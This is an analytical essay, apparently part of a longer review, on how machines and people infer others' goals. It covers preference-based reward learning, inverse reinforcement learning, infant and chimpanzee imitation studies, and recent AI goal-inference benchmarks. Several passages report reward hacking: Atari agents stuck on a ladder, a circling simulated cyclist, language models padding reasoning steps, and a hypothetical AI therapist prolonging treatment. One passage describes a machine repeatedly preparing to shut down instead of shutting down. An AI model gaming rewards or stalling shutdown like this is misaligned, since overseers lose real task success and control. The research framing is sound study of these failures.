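Marklund and colleagues cite evidence from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, when it should have jumped up to make the arrest.

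Montezuma's Revenge has both properties that Marklund and colleagues describe. The agent can finish the level only once, because the game then ends, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

However, these failures may not come from people's expectations about what happens next. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when they froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it. The frozen functions appear to come from runs in which a program rather than a person compared the clips, using only the game score and no expectation of what would follow. The ladder may have gained its reward in some other way, perhaps because clips that contain points also show the moments just before the agent scores them.

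In the same study, Ibarz and colleagues told their human judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Their answers created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human answers did clearly worse than those trained on the program's answers, although labelling errors also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge.

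### Does watching the whole task help?

The first theorem applies to the three-state example no matter how the learner got its reward function. The second and third theorems are about choices between short clips, and they don't show that a learner watching whole tasks will make the same mistake.

Such a learner sees that the porter never lingers at the theatre door, a fact that short clips can leave out. If she chooses well and a delivery is worth 20 points, this means the door's reward is at most about 0.2. That limit rules out exactly the errors that would leave the robot standing there. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also models people as going through unrewarding states to reach rewarding ones, so it doesn't need a separate reward to explain each step.

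This protection depends on the learner seeing the end as well as the means. If every recording stops at the theatre door, the learner may infer that people wanted to reach the door for its own sake. It can also mistake a means for an end if it assumes that people look less far ahead than they do, because it then has to explain their long-term plans by immediate rewards.

Alice's case is harder than the porter's. An assistant that records her meals but has no information about her health can only infer that she values the vegetables themselves. Years of observation won't correct this, because she has good reason to keep eating them, whereas the porter has good reason to leave the door. Even if the assistant has her health records, everything she has eaten so far may fit both wanting vegetables for their own sake and wanting them for her health.

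### Choices that lead to the same future

One way to find out whether Alice eats vegetables because she likes them or for her health is to offer her ice cream that she believes is just as healthy. If she switches to the ice cream, she probably wanted the vegetables for her health.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, apply the same idea to clips. If two clips end in the same state, whatever the person expects to happen next is the same for both, so it can't affect the choice. For clips that end differently, their learner estimates reward and value together, giving each clip the score

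total reward in the clip + V(final state)

V represents what the person expects to follow. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, the learner can recover the person's goal even if those expectations are false. They also think this may require weaker assumptions than inferring goals from actions alone, because a clip shows results as well as actions, and a person can judge how well things are going.

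One test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was a good place to be. The learner recovered the same goal from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square. Both simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

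The endings also have to match in everything the person judging the clips cares about. Two clips of the porter may both end at the theatre door, but if the patients are awake when one ends and asleep when the other does, the person may still be thinking about the patients' recovery.

### Different strategies for the same goal

Another approach is to watch several people pursue the same goal in different ways. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, point out that tennis players all want to win but have different styles of play. They give each strategy i a reward function with two parts:

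Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

R₀ is the goal everyone shares, Sᵢ is the preference specific to strategy i, and αᵢ is the weight on that preference. Training penalises large values of Sᵢ, which encourages the learner to put whatever the strategies share into R₀.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with adversarial IRL, which it builds on, in two simulated tasks. The first was balancing a pole on a moving cart, using 20 strategies such as letting the pole lean to one side. The second was moving a one-legged robot forwards by hopping or crawling. The shared reward correlated with the true reward at 0.998 in the first task and 0.943 in the second. For adversarial IRL, which fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.89. Its reward function combined the goal with features of particular strategies.

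They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for the successful demonstrations, and 1.28 after the researchers altered the recordings so that the ball was not returned. So the reward reflected something of the strokes' purpose as well as their form. But the learner was given the stroke type for each demonstration in advance, and the demonstrators in the simulated tasks were computer programs.

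This method can separate a goal from a personal style, but a step that everybody takes will look like part of the goal. Suppose one porter avoids the ward, another fits softer wheels and a third walks slowly past. The learner can infer that they all want quiet and that the detour is only one way of getting it, but not that they want quiet for the sake of the patients' recovery, because all three pursue recovery through quiet. To infer that, it would need to observe somebody helping a patient recover by making noise, such as a nurse waking a patient to give an urgent drug.

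### How one value depends on another

A learner could instead try to represent a person's reasons for wanting something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch flu. A list of how much she values each outcome could include both vaccination and avoiding flu, but it wouldn't show that she wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu.

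He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o from its own reward and its effects on other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

His simple version of the impact can be written as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The first bracket is how much the person cares about x, and the second is how much they believe o changes its probability. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0, and she thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination then inherits a value of 6. If the injection has a reward of −1 because it is unpleasant, the total value of vaccination is 5. If she were already immune to flu, vaccination would inherit no value.

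The probabilities have to describe what o causes. A discharge letter is strong evidence that a patient has recovered, but the porter wouldn't help anyone recover by printing more letters. De Font-Reaulx therefore suggests calculating what would follow if an outside intervention brought about o, which removes such misleading associations.

With such a model, a learner could infer attitudes that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values. Similarly, a learner that knew why the porter wants quiet could predict that she would want a squeaky ward door oiled, even if she has never come across one.

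He argues that inverse reinforcement learning obscures these connections, and that a learner that saw Miriam get vaccinated would naturally treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. This seems too strong, because a learner whose model includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it can represent her as wanting either the vaccination itself or protection from flu. But her behaviour may not show which explanation is right.

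De Font-Reaulx's formula leaves the same question open. If the porter gives quiet a value of 10, quiet could have a reward of 10 and no impact, no reward and an impact of 10, or some of each. A learner can tell these apart only by seeing what the porter does when the impact changes, as it does when the hospital empties the ward. Even then, a porter who keeps making the detour may want quiet for its own sake or may not have heard that the patients have gone. De Font-Reaulx presents no experiments, so it is unclear how accurately a machine could learn such a network of beliefs and values from real people.

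### Are instrumental goals enough for narrow tasks?

For a narrow task, the difference between means and ends might seem unimportant. Marklund and colleagues consider the view that a machine rewarded for reaching states people value will do the task as a person would. Christiano and colleagues' experiments give this view some support. In the racing game Enduro, human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and an agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm. A simulated four-legged robot also learned faster when the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright.

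But delivering trolleys is a narrow task too, and the robot still gets stuck at the door. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a destination. It learned to circle the destination, earning a reward each time it got closer.

Language models that solve mathematical problems show the same pattern when developers reward individual reasoning steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that the reward rose quickly under two such methods while the answers became repetitive and less accurate. Tying the reward for each step to the final outcome prevented this. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the step rewards taught a model to favor producing more "thinking" steps over solving the problem.

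The narrowness of the task matters less than whether the machine can keep collecting rewards for the means without reaching the end. In Enduro, there are always more cars to pass, so making progress and achieving the goal go together. The cyclist, however, could keep earning rewards by repeatedly approaching the destination without arriving. If moving away had lost it as much reward as moving closer earned, as in potential-based shaping, riding in circles would have gained it nothing.

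Continued supervision also helps. Ibarz and colleagues' agents didn't persist in exploiting their rewards when judges kept comparing clips during training, because a judge could mark down bad behavior soon after it appeared. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such corrections are enough in general. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. An AI that had learned to treat these short periods as rewarding might ask for them forever, since a cured patient would leave and bring it no more reward. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then get stuck on a different intermediate step.

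In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases in which AI systems exploit flawed objectives are harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective. They expect the danger to grow with the system's abilities, because finding extreme ways to satisfy an objective takes great competence. So instrumental goals may well be enough for a hospital robot of modest ability whose supervisors can see when the trolleys aren't arriving.

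Goals that people want only as a means to something else are a riskier basis for controlling more capable systems. Paul Christiano's case for narrow value learning relied partly on machines learning that people want to stay in effective control. Marklund and colleagues describe how this could go wrong if a machine rewards itself for the means. Suppose its users want it to shut down. Each step towards shutting down has value to them, and a learner that confuses value with reward will reward the machine for the steps themselves. The machine could then get more reward by repeatedly preparing to shut down than by shutting down.

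## How do people recognise the goals of others?

People often agree about one another's goals, and they could hardly do so without sharing some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Psychologists have studied such assumptions for decades, often in children too young to explain their reasoning. The psychologists show a child an adult using an object, then give the child the object and watch what the child does with it.

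### Finishing what an adult failed to do

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five specially made toys. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on both ends, and another was a loop of beads that fitted inside a cylinder. Ten children watched an adult complete each task. Another ten watched him try three times and fail because, for example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell beside the cylinder. He didn't look disappointed or say what he was trying to do. A third group saw him handle the toys without attempting the task, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

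| What the children saw | Trials in which they completed the task |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% |
| The adult trying and failing | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy without trying | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen success, and almost as quickly. A behavioural clone trained on the same failures would reproduce them, for example by dropping the beads on the table. The children could also copy arbitrary movements. When the adult handled the toys without attempting the task, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, nine of the ten children who watched him copied at least one of these movements.

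The dumbbell result has a simpler possible explanation. A child who copied the adult's outward pull would also pull the toy apart if their hands didn't slip. This explains the bead result less well, because an exact copy of the adult's movements would leave the beads outside the cylinder.

In a second experiment, with 60 children, half saw a person's hands slip off the toy dumbbell and half saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the first group then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the second. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, since the children did not know what such a device normally does.

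Children also seem to recognise a goal more easily if they can perform the action themselves. *Infant action understanding* reports that infants who had practised using a cane then copied the goal of an experimenter who used a tool. Among infants who had not practised, success depended on how skilled they already were at such actions. Practice may help by teaching children what the action does.

### The lamp and the blanket

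People's reasons for choosing one way of doing something over another are harder to work out. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who turned on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants in the first group touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% in the second. All the infants also touched it with their hands.

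Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. On their account, the infants assumed that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use her head, whereas an adult holding a blanket had no choice. This inference would be impressive because it takes the adult's options into account. A learner that ignores those options will conclude that the porter dislikes the service lift, when in fact her pass doesn't open it.

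The experiment had only 27 infants. Király, Gergely and Gergely Csibra later found a similar gap, 65% versus 24%, among 34 infants. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues found a gap in 12-month-olds but not in 9-month-olds, and only when the researchers tied the adult's hands to the table instead of just covering them.

Other researchers accept that the gap exists but explain it differently. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. They replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when she held the blanket. In a new version, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant by kicking a ball. This time 11 of 15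 infants copied her, although they should have done so rarely if they were reasoning about her options, because they had even more evidence that she couldn't use her hands.

Beisert and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving the adult's hands free but putting two boxes with red smiley faces on the table as a distraction. Of the 15 infants, 8 copied her, which falls between the two original results and is not reliably different from either. The researchers say their findings rule out the rational explanation, but that claim seems too strong for groups of 15.

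Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on posture. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they may find the movement easier to copy from an adult who does the same. In one of their tests, the adult's hands were occupied because she rested each one on a ball on the table, but infants still copied her often. However, posture can't explain why infants copied the adult once they were used to the blanket, because her hands weren't on the table then. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that the results of the posture experiments have other explanations.

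The largest of these tests found no gap. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies with 63 infants in all. Of the 37 who saw the adult's hands covered, 17 copied the head touch, as did 12 of the 26 who saw them free, which is 46% in both cases. A sample of this size would almost certainly have shown some difference if the true one were as large as the original 48 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. The adult also didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants may not have understood why she was holding the blanket.

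So infants of this age copy the unusual movement, and several experiments have found that they do so less when the adult is holding a blanket. But it is doubtful that they are reasoning about her choices. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, nevertheless presents the 2002 result as evidence that infants work out what is worth copying, and describes a similar experiment with dogs. The dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw, when using its mouth would have been easier. They copied the paw movement if the other dog's mouth had been free, but used their own mouths if the other dog had been carrying a ball. Huber leaves open whether this requires any idea of what the other dog was thinking. A dog might need only to compare the action with the result and the obstacles in the way.

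### Copying the steps or the result

Psychologists use *imitation* for copying somebody's actions and *emulation* for achieving the same result in one's own way. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared the two in 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland.

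A person used a stick to get a reward out of a box. She first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier. Then she opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. She did this with an opaque box and with a transparent one, which let observers see that the first step was useless. Half of each species began with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went into the top hole.

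| Group | With the opaque box | With the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that began with the transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the transparent box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, and those that started with the transparent box mostly skipped the step with the opaque box too. The children kept copying it, even though the experimenter had left the room and had told them to get the sticker reward however they liked.

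Some researchers doubt that the chimpanzees imitated anything, even with the opaque box. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so they may have learned only which holes to try. Horner and Whiten have better evidence of imitation from the door, which could slide or lift. Chimpanzees that had seen the person lift the door lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it, though there were only six animals in each group. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) used a procedure much like Meltzoff's and found a similar difference between the species. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results, while children often reproduced the actions.

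With the transparent box, the chimpanzees' method is clearly better because it gets the same food for less work. But this method depends on knowing which results matter. Suppose a trainee follows the hospital porter for a night and assumes that the porter's only goal is to deliver the trolley. The detour will look as useless as the hole in the top of the box, so the trainee will skip it and wake the patients. Copying the detour would avoid this, even if the trainee didn't understand the reason for it.

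### Why children copy useless steps

Psychologists studying why children do this have the same problem as a machine watching the porter. The child's behaviour could come from a false belief about the box, or from a goal that includes more than the sticker. Like Amin and Singh's learner, psychologists try to tell these explanations apart by rearranging the environment.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argue in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children copy useless steps because they falsely assume that whatever an adult does deliberately helps to produce the result. They called this copying *overimitation*. The children they tested often kept copying useless steps under time pressure, and even after direct warnings.

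*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes the best evidence for this view. Lyons and colleagues showed five-year-olds an adult who performed useless actions on a second, empty container before taking a reward from the first. When a bridge connected the two containers, children copied these actions. When the bridge was broken, so that nothing done to one container could affect the other, children performed the actions no more often than those who had seen no demonstration. The children were alone and had been told not to do anything "silly and extra". If they had simply wanted to be like the adult, they should have copied the actions whether or not the bridge was broken.

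False beliefs can't fully explain this copying, however. In other experiments, children copied useless actions that an adult performed after the reward was out of the box. In a study of five- to eight-year-olds, children who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards. In a 2014 experiment by Stefanie Hoehl and others, five-year-olds who were alone in the room kept performing the useless steps even after a second adult had shown them that the reward came out without those steps. They stopped only if the second adult had been communicative.

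Some of these children may copy to get on with the adult. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had two adults open the same box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed over the box. Children used the method of whichever adult had stayed. Even infants seem to connect copying with social ties. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* describes an experiment in which infants saw a character copy two others, one that took an efficient path and one that took an inefficient path. How long the infants looked at what happened next suggested that they expected the character to follow the inefficient one. When the character had only watched the other two, they expected it to follow the efficient one.

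Another possibility is that the child sees the way of acting as part of the goal. People sing "Happy Birthday" before cutting a cake without believing that the song helps to cut it. Similarly, a child might decide that this is how people play with the box, and that getting the sticker some other way doesn't count. The child's reward function would then include the steps as well as the sticker. When Ben Kenward and colleagues asked children why they planned to perform the useless step, many said they didn't know, though they could explain the necessary one. This suggests that the children had learned a rule rather than formed a false belief about the mechanism, though they may also believe things they can't put into words.

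The first demonstration children see affects which goal they infer. In a 2018 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, children who had first seen only the efficient method left out the useless steps completely. When another adult then demonstrated the longer version, a few children adopted parts of it, but most adopted none. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that an efficient first demonstration leads children to treat the task as getting the reward, while an inefficient one leads them to think the method matters. They conclude that causal beliefs and social motives both contribute, and that their relative influence depends on the situation.

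Children seem to overimitate more as they get older, whereas they should grow out of it if it were only a failure of understanding. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers overimitated more than younger ones. They argue that overimitation and the ability to copy selectively increase together as children's basic mental abilities develop. Andrew Whiten and colleagues found that adults as well as children copied a stranger's useless actions on a puzzle box when they didn't know they were in an experiment.

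### Adults as inverse planners

Researchers can ask adults directly what they think somebody wants. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people answer by *inverse planning*. In their account, an observer imagines how a sensible person would act under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions observed. Inverse planning is Bayesian IRL used as a description of human thought.

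In 2017 Baker and colleagues extended the idea to beliefs, using stories about a student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, which isn't there that day. He never reaches that truck, but his walk makes sense only if he wanted it most and thought he might find it.

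People also consider what somebody gave up. Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp found that people treat a choice as stronger evidence of a preference if the person choosing had to give up more. The porter's colleagues would reason in the same way if they took a ten-minute detour as a sign of greater concern for the patients than a two-minute one.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studied how people infer goals from instructions as well as actions. In the study, 120 adults in the United States watched short animations of a human and a robot working together in a maze with locked doors, coloured keys and four coloured gems. There were 20 animations in total. The human's goal was to pick up one of the gems, and the robot could help by fetching keys or opening doors. Half of the participants saw an instruction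 that the human gave the robot at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" At four or five points in each animation, participants marked every gem they thought was likely to be the goal.

The researchers compared these answers with a model that treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one plan. The probability of each goal g, given an instruction u and the actions so far, is

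P(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × P(a₁ | π_g) × … × P(aₜ | π_g)

where π_g is the team's plan for reaching that gem. The model assumes that the team's actions are Boltzmann-rational. To estimate how likely the instruction is under each plan, it picks out the steps that the robot would have to perform and uses a language model, a version of GPT-3, to calculate how probable the human's words would be as a request for those steps.

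Suppose each of four gems starts with a 25% chance of being the human's goal, and the human is nine times as likely to ask for the blue door to be unlocked if the goal is one of the two gems behind it than if it is one of the others. After the request, those two gems rise to 45% each and the others fall to 5%. If the human then takes a step that is three times as likely for the first of the two gems as for any other, that gem rises to 71% and the second falls to 24%. The request makes half of the gems unlikely, and the human's movements then help to decide between the remaining two.

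Human judgments followed the same pattern. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' average answers was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. People who saw the instruction also settled on the right gem sooner and with less doubt than people who saw only the movements.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A correlation of 0.96 shows that people's judgments rise and fall with the model's. But it is based on averages over about 30 people per animation, which can hide much disagreement between individuals. The correlation also doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because people and the model could make the same mistakes.

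Ying and colleagues did check for accuracy, since each animation had a correct answer and participants earned points for getting close to it. But the conditions were very favourable. Although the researchers altered some routes by hand to make them more varied and ambiguous, they created the routes with a planning program, so the human in the animation knew the whole maze and mostly took sensible steps towards one of four gems. The observer could see all four. A person watching a colleague at work has no fixed set of possible goals to choose from and can't be sure what the colleague knows.

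The experiments with children provide even less evidence about accuracy. Meltzoff mentions in a footnote that the adult in his experiment was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. The children who pulled it apart had therefore inferred a goal he didn't have, although almost any adult would have made the same inference.

The children with the puzzle box may have made the opposite error, or none at all. In an early trial, Horner and Whiten found that children thought the game was about copying and were keen to show how well they could do it. The researchers then had the experimenter leave the room to reduce this pressure. But a child who has watched an adult perform the same odd sequence three times might reasonably conclude that the adult cares about the sequence. Scoring the extra steps as useless then assumes that the sticker was the only goal, but the child had to work out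 what the goal was.

Outside the laboratory, observers can make serious mistakes when they can't see the steps that matter. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members saw goods arrive with European colonists but couldn't see how factories produced them. They chose to copy the actions whose purpose they couldn't see, building wooden planes and radio stations and drilling with wooden bayonets in the hope of persuading their ancestors to send goods too.

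These studies help identify the assumptions that people share. Observers expect others to take reasonably direct routes to what they want, to act on what they can see, and to do things deliberately and for a reason. They discount obvious accidents. Children who hear an adult say "Oops", for example, tend not to copy what the adult has just done. A machine with these assumptions would probably reach the same conclusions as most people.

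An inverse planning model that makes the same assumptions as people would also share their mistakes. Suppose thirty of the porter's colleagues know that the shorter corridor is open and assume that she knows it too. They would all say that she goes the long way round out of consideration for the patients, and a model with the same assumption would agree. If she believes that the corridor is shut, the colleagues and the model are all wrong, even though the correlation between their judgements is still close to 1.

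## What do current AI systems infer from watching people work?

A colleague who watches the porter make her detour can draw on years of knowledge about hospitals, sleep and good manners. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, learn from a vast amount of material about ordinary life, so they might make some of the same assumptions about a recording of somebody at work. They are already good at recovering how a task is done. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model recovered 14 common actions with over 90% accuracy from recordings of 25 spreadsheet sessions. Models have had more difficulty inferring why a person is doing a task.

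### What someone wants right now

Smart glasses could offer help before the wearer asks for it if their software could infer what the wearer wants. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao et al., 2025) measures how well models do this. For the benchmark, 348 people wore camera glasses made by Meta and acted out short scenes from 165 scripts, producing 3,477 recordings that total about 29 hours. Each script came with a goal that a digital assistant could carry out. In one, a person puts an object in the recycling bin while an object of a different type is still in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether the second object is recyclable. The models also received transcripts of any speech, invented phone data such as calendars and messages, and descriptions of earlier recordings of the same person.

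On multiple-choice questions with four fairly similar options, people picked the scripted goal 93% of the time and the best model 84%. People answered questions only about recordings where the clues were visible or audible and annotators had agreed almost perfectly about the details, so 93% probably overstates how well they would do on the other recordings.

When the models had to state the goal in their own words, the best of them, GPT-4.1, scored only 55%, although it had scored 88% on multiple choice across the full set. As with the four gems in Ying and colleagues' maze, a short list of possible goals makes the right one much easier to identify. The 55% is an average mark from a second language model, which compared each answer with the script and gave 1 for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one. Forty very relevant answers and thirty borderline ones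 out of a hundred would therefore also score 55%. People don't fully agree on relevance either, as two people's rankings of pairs of suggested goals matched only about 75% of the time.

The people in that study were acting, whereas *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 54 novices doing open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, where they could form their own goals. The 120 recordings total 67.5 hours, and the participants thought aloud as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the narration and video to write the immediate goal of each segment, such as making a progress bar, and three wrong alternatives. The researchers checked the results and kept 89%.

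Eight models then had to pick the right goal based on 32 silent frames. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 71%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 65% under a stricter rule that required it to prefer the right answer to each wrong one in a separate comparison.

The models were much worse at recognising how the work was going. The best model was right 45% of the time when sorting segments into nine states, including debugging, frustration and confident work. The most common error was to mistake frustration or debugging for purposeful work or exploration. An inverse reinforcement learner makes the same error when it assumes that people choose well. If someone undoes a change four times because she is lost, the learner would treat this as evidence of exacting taste.

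### Newer models and harder cases

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much better. Newer models have taken similar tests and still do worse than people.

In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) cut first-person videos of cooking, repairs, gardening and other everyday work into 3,014 steps of up to ten seconds. Each clip stops just before the step's result becomes visible. A model has to state what the person is trying to do, why the step matters to the larger job, and what will probably come next. Another language model scores the answers out of 100 for how closely they match the annotators' descriptions. On a sample of 320 steps, people averaged 70.7, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, the best of 15 models, averaged 53.8. Both did worst at predicting the next action, which isn't surprising, because people judged that about a third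 of the clips had several reasonable continuations.

The models seem to get much of their score from recognising a familiar scene. Pan and colleagues examined four of them more closely. Three answered better when shown only the last frame than when shown the whole clip, and only one of the four clearly benefited from seeing the frames in the right order. Adding 15 seconds of earlier video lowered the scores, perhaps because 16 frames then had to cover a longer period.

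A single frame is often enough to infer a person's goal. Someone holding a knife over a carrot, for example, probably wants to chop it. A single frame would be much less useful with the porter, because a picture of her in the longer corridor just shows a woman delivering a trolley. A model would need footage of her passing the turning to the shorter corridor to have evidence of another purpose.

In *Omni Demand Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the obvious reading fails. Their benchmark, published in September, contains 2,078 scenes in which somebody says something that may or may not be a request to an AI assistant. Most scenes are computer-generated, and actors performed the rest. When a scene was meant to depend on context, the researchers rejected any script whose words alone revealed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of 14 models, recovered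 83% of the details supported by the spoken request, but only 45% of those it had to infer from sights, sounds or earlier conversation. It also responded to 41% of the scenes in which nobody wanted anything from it. The people in these scenes were talking to a machine, or seemed to be, so the benchmark is only indirectly about watching work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is a 2026 model, and it too had trouble with what people leave unsaid.

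A model can infer more from a video by going through it several times. In *SERUM*, Phu, de Langis and colleagues (2026) have a small model alternate between labelling a person's actions and their intentions, using the labels from earlier passes each time. "Looking at a phone" can become "checking map directions" once the model has inferred that the person is trying to get somewhere. On a pilot set of YouTube videos, the set of labels stabilized after about eight passes. Five colleagues of the researchers judged 90% of a sample of intention labels to be accurate, but these colleagues weren't the people in the videos. Stable labels can also be wrong, because a mistaken intention changes how the model labels the actions that are supposed to be evidence for it.

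Other systems watch continuously. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant called Coco that examines screenshots, guesses the user's immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. It adapts based on which offers the user accepts or dismisses. In a week-long study with ten people, its score for judging when they wanted help rose from 0.20 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. That score doesn't show how often Coco guessed the goal correctly.

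### From habits to motivations

Some researchers want to know what motivates people as well as what they are doing. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that turns records of computer use into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. Many are plain facts, such as that the user times work sessions with a particular website.

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer motivations from such facts. A language model first describes what the user did in a day. It then looks for observations that conflict with each other or form a pattern, and proposes a motivation to explain each group. Finally, it repeats this process on the proposals from several days to find motivations that persist.

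An observation can belong to more than one group, because its meaning depends on the other observations the model groups it with. Someone juggling administrative tasks may be taking on too much if she has also volunteered for extra duties, or procrastinating if she has left more important work unfinished.

Nine people recorded at least four days of computer use and then rated statements about themselves from both systems, 174 in all, on a scale from −3 to +3. For revealing something important about who they were, the new statements averaged 1.17 and the older system's averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the older ones 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth didn't reduce accuracy, because this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). That conclusion seems too generous, since the new statements did score lower and a study of nine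 people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

### A ladder from clicks to life goals

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) trace people's immediate goals further, to the larger goals they serve. Their system, Tempo, sorts what happens on a person's computer into four levels. The highest is *strivings*, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for the pursuits that people keep returning to in different parts of their lives.

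| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One event on the screen | Searching for "Gareth Bale retirement" |
| Action | Operations that serve one immediate purpose | Following up a chat about football by reading about Bale's career |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Managing homesickness through music, food, news and family messages |
| Striving | A pursuit that outlasts any one project | Keeping up cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

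Before the recording starts, the user answers twelve questions about topics such as daily routines, sources of stress and recent life changes, but not about their goals. Tempo then takes screenshots, and Gemini 3 Flash describes them and extracts the operations. When enough operations have accumulated, or the user has been inactive for a while, the model groups them into actions. It starts a new action when the purpose seems to change, even if the user stays in the same program. It also records which actions follow one another or overlap.

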